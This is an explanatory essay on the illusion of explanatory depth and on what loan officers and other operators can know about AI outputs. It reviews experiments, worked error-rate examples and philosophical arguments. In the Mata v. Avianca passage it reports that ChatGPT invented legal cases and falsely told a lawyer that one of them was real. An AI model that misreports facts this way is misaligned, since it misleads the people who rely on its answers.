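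Meyers and colleagues offer two other accounts. In the first, people have separate illusions about separate things, and failing to explain one makes them feel generally ignorant, which lowers their confidence about the rest. In the second, people have a single broad overconfidence, which any difficult explanation can reduce. The second account contradicts Rozenblit and Keil's conclusion that the illusion is specific to causal knowledge. One way to choose between the accounts would be to ask people to explain a recipe and see whether their ratings of how well they understand zippers change. Roeder and Nelson (2015) tried something like this in an unpublished manuscript and found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered ratings of other items. But they had no comparison group that explained nothing, so their result cannot show which account is right.

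The experiments have weaknesses. In the third, 145 people finished the copying task but only 119 finished the explaining task, which suggests that some dropped out when they saw that they had to write an explanation. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but note that the effect was smaller in the experiment with more dropouts, whereas they would expect it to be larger if dropouts had caused it. Each person also explained only one item, so the results for explained items come from far fewer ratings than those for unexplained ones. In the second experiment, ratings fell more for explained items than after copying, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, and only on a one-sided test.

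Wilson used a different design and also found that the drop in ratings spread to devices people had not explained. Sixty-nine students rated how well they understood twelve devices. They then explained six of them, re-rating each one straight afterwards, and finally re-rated the other six. Ratings fell for both sets, and fell further for the unexplained devices. The order may partly explain the larger drop, since the students always re-rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations.

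But Wilson also found some support for the usual account, that people lower their ratings because they notice gaps in their explanations. Research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, such as one part pushing another. Students who had written fewer links lowered their ratings of the explained devices more, but the number of links did not predict how far they lowered their ratings of the unexplained devices. In a second experiment, the number of links no longer predicted the drop once Wilson controlled for differences between individuals, although the students' own sense of how complete their explanations were still did. People most likely respond partly to the particular gaps they find and partly to a general loss of confidence.

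A bank officer who has just failed to explain something difficult may rate their understanding of the scoring model lower without having learned what they don't know about it.

### Second thoughts and misunderstood questions

The people who copied out a description of a room also lowered their ratings, so some of the fall in these experiments was not caused by explaining. The effect was very small (about 0.10 on the scale on which 0.2 counts as small), but many earlier studies had no such comparison group, and Meyers and colleagues think it could account for some published results. People may think harder the second time, and they may also take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

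Wilson discusses another statistical possibility, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them. That could explain why somebody who first answered 7 later answers 5. It doesn't explain well why the average itself would fall, because very low first ratings should rise.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz raise a more serious objection. Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate "how well you feel you understand" each item, without saying what kind of understanding they meant. Participants might first have rated how well they knew what a zipper does, and then, after being asked to explain its mechanism, rated how well they knew the mechanism. Their ratings would then have fallen because they were answering a different question, not because they had discovered that they overestimated their understanding.

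To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked 83 students to explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some received the original instructions, while others were told from the start to rate how deeply they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. The specific instructions made the drop in ratings considerably smaller, with an effect size of 0.60. The illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

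The same experiment tested whether people know more than they write down. Before explaining, some students listed similar devices and compared them, which the researchers expected to bring out knowledge that would otherwise go unmentioned. The drop was instead larger for these students, so they apparently did not have a better explanation that they had failed to write down.

Misunderstanding the question cannot fully explain why participants' ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants sample explanations before the first rating, and Meyers and colleagues found that ratings still fell after they told people to think about the chain of causes. The objection also overlaps with one of the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed, that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. The disagreement is over whether participants hold a false belief about their own understanding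 or merely read an ambiguous question in the natural way.

That distinction matters more to psychologists than it would to a bank. If a manager asks "Do you understand how the system works?", an officer may take this as a question about how to use it and answer truthfully. Whichever side is right, the manager won't have learned whether the officer could explain a refusal. The result does suggest that managers could easily improve the question by asking about the specific thing the employee will have to explain.

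### How long the correction lasts

Meyers and colleagues did not measure how long people stay humbled, but guessed that the effect was short-lived. Wilson brought 133 students back to the laboratory 7 to 10 days after they had explained six devices. Their ratings of how well they understood the devices had risen again, but were still well below where they had started.

The students also gave low ratings to six devices that were not in the first session, such as a vacuum cleaner and a humidifier, averaging 2.91 against 3.13 for the devices they had explained the week before. Wilson suggests that the students had become more cautious about new items too. But no group rated the new devices without having been through the first session, so students may simply find humidifiers harder to understand than can openers. There was also no group that only gave ratings in the first session, so the study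 cannot show how much of the lasting fall came from explaining.

Twenty-two of the students said they had looked up at least one of the devices between sessions. Wilson reasonably left those ratings out of the analysis, but outside a laboratory, looking something up might be the most useful result of a failed explanation.

It is uncertain whether people act differently in other ways after finding that they cannot explain something. In earlier work by Meyers and colleagues, people who had tried and failed to explain an economic issue were more willing to revise their opinion towards the view of professional economists than towards the view of the general public. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate a well-known finding that explaining a policy moderates people's political views. Their participants admitted to understanding the policies less well, but their views stayed just as extreme.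 An officer who learned to doubt their understanding of a model might still follow its label.

### What people know without the mechanism

The experiments give good reason to distrust confidence as evidence of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a work of philosophy, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people, possibly including scientists, often have one without the other. A person who says they can explain something may well be right, but the way to find out is to have them explain it.

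People who fail to explain something can still know something about it. Keil, who helped discover the illusion, has devoted much of his later work to how people get by despite it. He points out that scientists have gaps in their knowledge too. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals are processed, and they rely on colleagues who know more. They can do this sensibly because they know which colleagues to trust and when they need help.

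*Running on Empty?* argues that laypeople, both children and adults, learn broad causal patterns without learning the mechanisms beneath them, and use those patterns to judge experts and their explanations. Chuey, Lockhart and Keil argue that learning about a mechanism refines people's intuitions even though they remember few of the details.

A driver who cannot explain an ignition system may still notice that the car sounds wrong and know to take it to a mechanic. Similarly, a loan officer who cannot explain how a model produces its labels might notice that a label makes no sense for a particular customer and know which analyst to call.

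## Do people overrate their understanding of AI systems too?

In several experiments, people overrated their understanding of AI systems much as they do with zippers. One difference is that a loan officer facing an unfamiliar scoring system may begin by admitting ignorance, which banks and regulators hope explanations will remedy. The experiments suggest that explanations can make people feel they understand a system better without improving their test results as much.

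### Lay people in the lender's seat

Chromik and colleagues put people with little knowledge of AI in a position close to the loan officer's. Participants acted as lenders on a fictional website where individuals lend to one another. A table listed 16 loan requests and the estimated risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The estimates came from a real model, the forest of 100 decision trees that used seven facts about each applicant.

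In the table, facts that raised the estimate were shaded red and facts that lowered it were shaded blue, with stronger colours for larger effects. The researchers used SHAP to calculate each effect relative to the average risk of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants took seven percentage points off that figure. Participants could also view more requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

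Forty people from a university mailing list took part in supervised video calls. Another 107, all with degrees, did the study alone through Prolific, a website that pays people to participate in research. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

The procedure resembled Rozenblit and Keil's. The online group first spent five minutes with the predictions alone. Both groups then explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the model used and what it predicted, 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more, and 7 meant they understood the effect of particular values and how the facts interacted.

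| Average rating after | Supervised group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood the model better after seeing the shading. Some of that increase may come from spending more time with the model, since nobody spent the second period without shading.

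The test was harder than participants expected. In six of the eight questions, they read an applicant's details and chose one of five bands for the model's risk estimate. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86. When participants chose the wrong band, it was often close to the right one, so they had learned something about the model.

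People can score low without having overrated themselves. A rating of 4 means only that someone knows, for example, that credit history matters more than education, and they can know that without being able to say whether the model will put an applicant's risk at 11% or 29%. There is better evidence in how participants reacted to their results. They lowered their ratings, which they would not have done if they had expected to do so badly. The online group's final ratings of their understanding were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanation.

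The study cannot show whether the shading improved anyone's predictions, since no group took the test without it.

### Writing an explanation and seeing the score

After trying to write an explanation, 48% of participants in the supervised group and 25% in the online group marked themselves down by at least a point. The average rating fell in both groups, but the drop was statistically significant only in the supervised group. After seeing the test results, 45% of supervised participants and 67% of online participants marked themselves down, and the drop in the average was significant in both groups.

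The most likely reason for the difference is effort. Supervised participants spent almost ten minutes on average exploring the shaded table and about eleven writing, while online participants spent less than four minutes exploring and under seven writing. Someone who quickly writes a few general sentences may never reach the step they cannot explain. Online participants were also more confident in their predictions, even though these were further from the model's. Supervision may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers recruited the two groups differently and did not assign people to them at random.

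In the experiments on household devices, some people may have lowered their ratings merely because researchers kept asking. Repetition alone would not explain the online group's ratings, which were almost identical three times in a row and then dropped by a full point when participants saw their results. But a poor score on a test about capital cities would lower people's confidence too, so the final drop shows that participants were overconfident about the model without showing that they were especially overconfident about causes.

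Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where the confidence came from. They scanned the colours for patterns, noticed unusual applicants and made up rules from them. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooked the effect of other facts such as gender. Some assumed that more of something, such as dependants, would always push the risk the same way, and judged the model illogical when it did not. They could follow the explanation for a single applicant but struggled to tell how far it applied to others.

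If a bank asked its officers to write down how its scoring system works, it might learn little from those who rushed. Checking their predictions of the system's scores would expose gaps in their understanding whether or not they rushed the explanation.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

People can also understand an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning algorithms. Participants saw explanations of models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease. The researchers chose simple models with fully visible workings so that every explanation would be faithful and any mistake would be the reader's.

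Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart ranking the factors by their overall importance to the model;
- a map showing how the prediction for one person changed as two factors varied;
- a counterfactual explanation;
- the structure of the model itself, as a tree or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important factor. It did not show whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars gave each factor's importance but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. A bank officer could similarly read "income: very important" on a chart and tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped, even though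 the chart does not show that.

Participants judged the first kind of statement fairly well when they had the map (85% correct) or the bar chart (68%), and less well with the counterfactual (53%) or the model's structure (50%). They did much worse on the second kind. Even with the counterfactual, which produced the best results, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the third who would be right by guessing randomly among the three options. People who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second.

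Confidence was also misleading when participants judged what the explanation left out. For the bar chart and the model's structure, those who invented a conclusion were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing. When participants judged what the explanation did contain, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead, but their evidence is mixed. The counterfactual explanation was hard to follow and misled fewer people. The explanation of the model's structure was just as hard to follow, yet participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two clear charts. Participants may also have answered some questions from general knowledge, since many people have heard that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes. Real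 operators, such as loan officers, could likewise use their beliefs about borrowers to fill gaps in a chart.

### Data scientists make the mistake too

Training in machine learning does not reliably prevent these errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also had one of two explanation tools, either SHAP or a display of the workings of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each factor so that people can inspect it directly.

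The researchers built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything odd. One saw the jump in the chart, did not know why it was there and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

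In a survey, researchers asked 197 people with machine learning experience what the axes meant on charts that explained a model. On the chart that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis showing the factors' scores, and more than half did not understand it at all. The researchers had scrambled some charts so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model but were no less inclined to call it ready for use.

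In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), 119 machine learning practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. Those working with ordinary code and no built-in explanations got 59% right and spent almost twenty minutes on the questions. Those with explanation tools got between 41% and 44% right and spent three to five minutes. Many of their mistakes were answers that looked obvious from the charts.

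The comparison was not entirely clean, because people in the first group could ask for hints, at least one of which contained an explanation chart. They used about twice as many hints as those with the simplest tools. The experiment may therefore tell us more about the value of working slowly and looking for an explanation when needed than about the harm of having one.

The two studies found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a fairly strong correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). This may be because the survey asked people to read facts off a chart, such as which factor came third, while the experiment's questions offered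 tempting wrong conclusions. Data scientists may know whether they can read a chart without knowing whether they have drawn the right conclusion from it. Xuan and colleagues found roughly the same among lay people.

Neither study tested loan officers. Finding faults in a dataset is harder than explaining one refusal, and an officer might recognise an implausible borrower that a data scientist would miss. But given the results, a short course on reading SHAP charts is unlikely to be enough to prevent overconfidence.

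### When people admit that they do not understand

Without an explanation, people may be more modest about how well they understand algorithms than about how well they understand other people. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. Participants overrated their understanding of how doctors make medical decisions and believed they understood doctors' decisions better than those of algorithms. This made them more reluctant to use the algorithms.

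On this evidence, a bare label might produce less of an illusion than a label with a chart, because an officer who sees only "high risk" has nothing to mistake for an explanation of how the system works. Cadario and colleagues also found that brief explanations made people feel they understood algorithms better and made them more willing to use them. An experiment with online adverts for a skin cancer app suggested that this works outside the laboratory too. The researchers welcome the result because they want patients to accept useful technology. But a stronger feeling of understanding helps someone who must answer for a decision only if their actual understanding has also improved.

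People are not always modest about how well they understand an AI system that gives no explanations, though. Chromik and colleagues' online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after a few minutes with 16 unexplained predictions, a rating that amounts to claiming to know which facts mattered most. Seeing a series of outputs, as a loan officer does every day, may be enough to make people feel that they see the pattern.

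Some explanations also lower perceived understanding. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan-decision experiment in which people given counterfactual explanations said they understood the AI's information less well than people given the AI's output without one. They also said they understood their explanations less well than people who saw each factor's contribution. Counterfactuals misled the fewest people of any explanation type in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, so finding an explanation hard to understand may sometimes be a useful warning. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and neither tested that idea directly.

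### The same text from a chatbot

How people receive an explanation may affect their confidence, even when the wording stays the same. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing.

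The chatbot group had the largest gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings of their own explanations. It also explained the answers less accurately than the students who received the texts directly. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must have come from getting it through a chatbot. Perhaps asking a question and getting a fluent reply feels more like working something out than reading a page does, or perhaps the students read the chatbot's answers less carefully.

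The second possibility affects how to interpret the gap, which could grow because students expected too much of themselves or because they then wrote worse explanations. Either would cause the same problem in practice. The students explained the subject they had asked about, not how the chatbot worked, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how well people understand AI systems. It is most relevant to an officer who asks an AI assistant why the bank's model rated an applicant "high risk" and then has to explain the answer to the applicant.

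### Staff who use AI at work

Students and online volunteers differ from bank staff in ways that could shift the results in either direction. They spent only minutes with the model, knew little about lending and had nothing to lose by being wrong. An officer sees the system's labels for months and could get better at predicting them, especially by guessing each label before looking at it. Experience helps less with learning whether the labels are right, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An officer with a queue of applications may also give each explanation about as much attention as the online participants did.

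Research suggests that professionals also overrate their understanding of AI systems. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested human resources managers, who are operators in much the same sense as the loan officer, on recruitment software that makes recommendations. Explanations did not consistently improve the managers' tested understanding. Counterfactual explanations and explanations of the model's criteria either made no difference or lowered scores, particularly among managers with low or medium AI literacy. Managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that the explanations helped, but their tested understanding was lower. The managers assessed their own literacy, so some may have belonged in a lower group. A bank that chose its AI specialists by asking staff how much they knew could easily choose the wrong people.

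Medicine offers plenty of evidence, but studies often measure whether clinicians think they understand AI explanations rather than whether they do. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians could understand the explanations, and 25 of them reported a positive effect. But the studies typically relied on clinicians' ratings of clarity, structured tasks or usability questionnaires, so the count of 25 mixes perceived understanding with tested understanding. One of the 33 found that clinicians' actual comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

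Other research on health professionals has the same weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that researchers asked, and many only asked people whether they agreed that an explanation was easy to understand or had helped them. One study did better by comparing how important participants thought each factor was with its actual importance in the model. Newer work outside medicine has this problem too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding explanations written by a language model to charts of AI decisions raised users' perceived understanding, with an effect size of 0.47, and their trust. Chromik and colleagues' online study would also have seemed successful if the researchers had stopped after the second rating.

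Professionals can approve of an explanation before they understand it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One clinician liked seeing a particular blood test ranked at the top because they would have guessed the same. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared up such confusion, and most then called the charts intuitive. But a chart that matches a clinician's expectations will feel convincing even if the clinician couldn't predict what the model would do with the next patient.

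*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), based on interviews with twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, found that ease of understanding helped determine whether people trusted an AI tool, used it and thought they could defend it. If buyers judge ease of understanding by how clear a tool feels, they may favour the tools that leave staff most confident, without checking whether staff can explain the outputs.

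The size of the effect probably varies with expertise. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in research on skin disease, the benefits and risks of AI explanations depended on the user's expertise. Chromik and colleagues warn that doctors and risk managers may reason differently from the lay people they tested. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect overconfidence among loan officers, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

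Some professionals do not claim to understand the model. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, describes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but had no interest in the model. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works," one resident physician said. A loan officer who took that view would be less likely to overrate their knowledge of how the model works.

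## What can an operator realistically know about an output?

A loan officer who cannot explain how a model arrived at "high risk" can still know a good deal about the label. Some of that information is in the applicant's file, and some, such as how often the label is wrong, has to come from the bank or the provider. The officer usually cannot know how the model computed the label or what it would do with an applicant unlike any in its tests, and sometimes the developers cannot either.

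### What the officer can find out alone

The officer can check the inputs. If the officer typed in a monthly income of £2,400 and the payslips show £4,200, the officer has reason to distrust the label, however good the model is. But the officer can check only the inputs they can see, and the bank's software may add credit agency data that never appears on the screen.

The officer may also know facts that the model did not receive, as the German bank adviser knew about the customer's severance pay. To use such facts properly, the officer needs a list of the model's inputs. Without one, an officer who worries about an applicant's recent job change might mark the applicant down for it when the model has already done so.

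Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen can check an output more directly. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system there that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a likely cardiac arrest. It does not show which part of the conversation triggered the alert. The dispatcher then asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and decides whether to tell the caller to start chest compressions. The dispatcher could later defend that decision by citing the caller's answers, without knowing anything about the neural network behind the alert.

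The system alone recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts rarely acted on them adequately, and did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers without alerts. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers did not trust the system, perhaps because it raised many false alarms and did not explain its outputs. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that nobody has studied the reasons. Whatever they were, giving people a way to check an output does not ensure that they will use it well.

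### A citation anyone can look up

The lawyers whom courts have punished for citing invented cases could easily have checked their outputs. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and the resulting filing cited decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. He said he had not realised that it could invent cases.

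In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In January 2024 a federal appeals court took the same approach in *Park v. Kim*, where a lawyer had cited one non-existent decision. The court referred her to its disciplinary panel and said that lawyers must at least read the decisions they cite, and so confirm that those decisions exist.

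Neither court faulted the lawyers for being unable to explain how ChatGPT produces text. The lawyers could have met their duty by finding each decision in a legal database and reading it, whatever had produced the citation. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes invents sources would have helped Schwartz, but he did not need to know why it does so.

Other operators cannot always check an output before they act on it.

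| Output | How an operator can check it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | Find and read the decision | Before filing |
| Cardiac arrest alert | Ask the caller about consciousness and breathing | During the call |
| Suspected skin cancer | Order a biopsy | Usually before major treatment |
| "High risk" label, loan approved | See whether the borrower repays | Months or years later |
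| "High risk" label, loan refused | No direct check | Never |

The label is a prediction, so the officer has no fact to check it against when deciding on the loan. If the officer refuses the loan, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem in medicine in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous, it is hard to tell afterwards that the operation was unnecessary. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. A bank could run a comparable trial by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model labels high risk, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

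An officer can therefore check the facts behind a prediction about one applicant, but not the prediction. To judge how far to trust the prediction, the officer needs to know how similar predictions turned out.

### What somebody else has to supply

The officer first needs to know what the label means. "High risk" could mean that the applicant is likely to miss one payment in the next year or likely never to repay, and a bank might sensibly treat those applicants differently. Predictions are easy to misread. In a well-known medical example, a neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death gave lower estimates for patients with asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The estimates could be accurate for patients who received the usual care, but a doctor who used them to decide who needed care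 would have made a dangerous mistake.

Operators also need to know when the system works badly. According to Hildt, the Copenhagen system used a Danish language model and had limitations with callers who had dialects or accents or did not speak Danish. A dispatcher cannot discover this from a few calls, but one who has been told should be less reassured by the absence of an alert when the caller has a strong accent.

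This kind of information can partly substitute for an explanation of how a system works. Amann and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on AI considers explainability useful but not essential to a trustworthy system. If a system isn't explainable, the group expects other kinds of openness, such as documentation of the data and clear communication about the system's capabilities and limits.

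### How often "high risk" is right

The most useful thing a bank could tell its officer about the label is probably how often it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them would default if approved. The model correctly labels 160 of these 200 (80%) as high risk. It also wrongly labels 160 of the other 800 (20%) as high risk.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
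| Labelled high risk | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not labelled high risk | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 320 people with the label, half would have repaid. An officer with these figures could tell an applicant, "About half the people who get this label would default," without knowing how the model works. The label is still informative, because an applicant chosen at random has a 20% chance of defaulting, compared with 50% for someone with the label and about 6% for someone without it.

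The provider could truthfully advertise this model as 80% accurate, since it classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly. An officer might easily take that to mean that an applicant with the label has an 80% chance of defaulting. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, give a more extreme example, an imaginary system that predicts which students will fail a physics exam. It is right about 93% of 1,000 students, yet only 30 of the 80 students it flags (37.5%) fail. Because only 50 of the 1,000 students fail, wrongly flagging 50 of the other 950 is enough to outnumber the correct warnings.

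For the same reason, the officer's figure can go out of date even if the model's two error rates stay the same. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants would default, the model would correctly label 80 of them "high risk" and wrongly give 180 others the same label. The label would then be right only 31% of the time.

An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 applicants are self-employed and 20 of these would default. The model labels 16 of the 20 as high risk, but also labels 40 of the 80 who would repay. The label is right for 16 of the 56 self-employed people who receive it, or 29%, and for 144 of the other 264 people with the label, or 55%. The total is still 160 right and 160 wrong. An officer who knew only the overall figure would mislead a self-employed applicant by saying that the label is right half the time.

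In reality nobody would know the figures this precisely, because the bank would have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. The bank should tell the officer how it made that estimate as well as the result.

### What stays out of reach

The officer cannot follow the computation that produced the label. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that no person or group can follow the computation of a black-box algorithm. If someone stopped the program halfway through, nobody could describe its state, reconstruct how it got there or predict what it would do next. This is true of large neural networks but not of every model that banks use. A specialist could work through a points-based scorecard in minutes and, with patience, trace one applicant through a forest of 100 decision trees. The officer would have neither the access nor the training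 to trace the trees, and the full trace would be too long to put in a letter.

The officer also cannot say which past loans led to this label. Training fits a model to thousands of cases at once, so a label rarely comes from one or two identifiable borrowers. Researchers can estimate how much particular cases influenced an output, but this requires expertise and access to the model and its training data.

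An operator also cannot be sure how the model will treat an applicant unlike those in its tests. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) write that nobody, including its developer, knows in advance what rules a deep learning system will use for unforeseen information. An officer who notices that an applicant is unusual, perhaps because they have just returned from ten years abroad, has good reason to trust the label less but still does not know which way it is likely to be wrong.

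A model tested on one kind of case may become unreliable on it when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate the danger for people with that postcode. A lender's model could similarly overestimate the risk of lending in a town whose main employer laid people off but has since recovered.

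### Whether a good record is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether people may rely on a system they cannot explain if it has a good enough record. The strongest precedent for doing so comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully knowing why it helps. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

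Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability. For the loan model, these would mean testing it against known results, checking that its findings do not depend on some quirk in its design, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking credit experts to assess it.

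In the loan example, it matters exactly what the officer is supposed to believe. If the figures are sound, the model's label justifies believing that the applicant belongs to a group in which about half would default. It does not justify believing that this applicant will default, because the label is right only half the time.

Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Doctors can all accept the warning as reliable and still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. For a lender, the choice depends partly on money. Half of the 320 people with the label would repay a loan. If the bank loses £5,000 on each default and earns £1,000 on each repaid loan, lending to all of them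 would lose £800,000 and earn £160,000, so the bank would have good reason to refuse them all.

That is hard on an applicant who would have repaid, and it leads to the first objection, that a good average record does not show whether a particular decision is right. Kieser and colleagues argue that a teacher deciding whether to send one student to summer school needs to know how uncertain the prediction about that student is. Similarly, a loan model might give the same label to two applicants whose estimated risks of default are 35% and 90%. Showing the officer both estimates would help, provided the bank had checked that about 35% of people with the first estimate actually default. But each estimate would still describe how often similar people default, and no record, however detailed, can show whether this applicant will.

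Véliz and colleagues also object that an opaque output can hide value judgements. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, which the doctor and patient cannot question because they cannot see them. A risk label hides a simpler judgement, because whoever chose the level at which risk becomes "high" also decided how many applicants the bank was willing to turn away even though they would have repaid. The officer could explain that choice to an applicant if the bank disclosed it.

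Véliz and colleagues also find an inconsistency in the case for reliability. Durán and Jongsma argue that trust does not require transparency, but they also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. If so, somebody still has to look inside the model, though it need not be the operator. Durán and Jongsma expect doctors to know the algorithm's limitations and be able to work with it, but not to understand it fully. They note that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though many could not explain how the scanners work.

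The last objection is that the affected person is owed reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend mainly on understanding why the decision is correct, and less on transparency about the algorithm. A success rate does not provide that understanding. An applicant who hears that the label is right half the time has learned something important, but still does not know what in their file counted against them or which fact to dispute.

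This objection is stronger in lending than in medicine. A patient and a doctor usually both want the treatment to work, so its record gives both a reason to use it. A bank can profit from a model that wrongly refuses many people, so the model's record may give the bank an excellent reason to rely on it without giving a refused applicant any reason to accept the result.

### How well people explain their own decisions

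The officer may not be able to give reliable reasons even for their own part in the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people failed to notice what had influenced them. They concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by recalling what went on in their minds. Such explanations are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

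In one experiment, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged the quality of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the right-most article far more often than chance. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that position had affected them.

An experiment by Bem and McConnell is closer to the officer's situation. People wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones. An officer who sees "high risk" before reading the file might similarly come to believe that the applicant had looked doubtful from the start.

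Critics have questioned what the clothing experiment shows. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on how people invent explanations, suggests that an item's position may have made it look brighter to some people. Someone who said they chose the brightest stockings would then have reported their reason correctly, even though they were wrong about the stockings. Others may have thought the researchers wanted them to justify their choice, and never tried to say what had caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the experiment does not show that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy.

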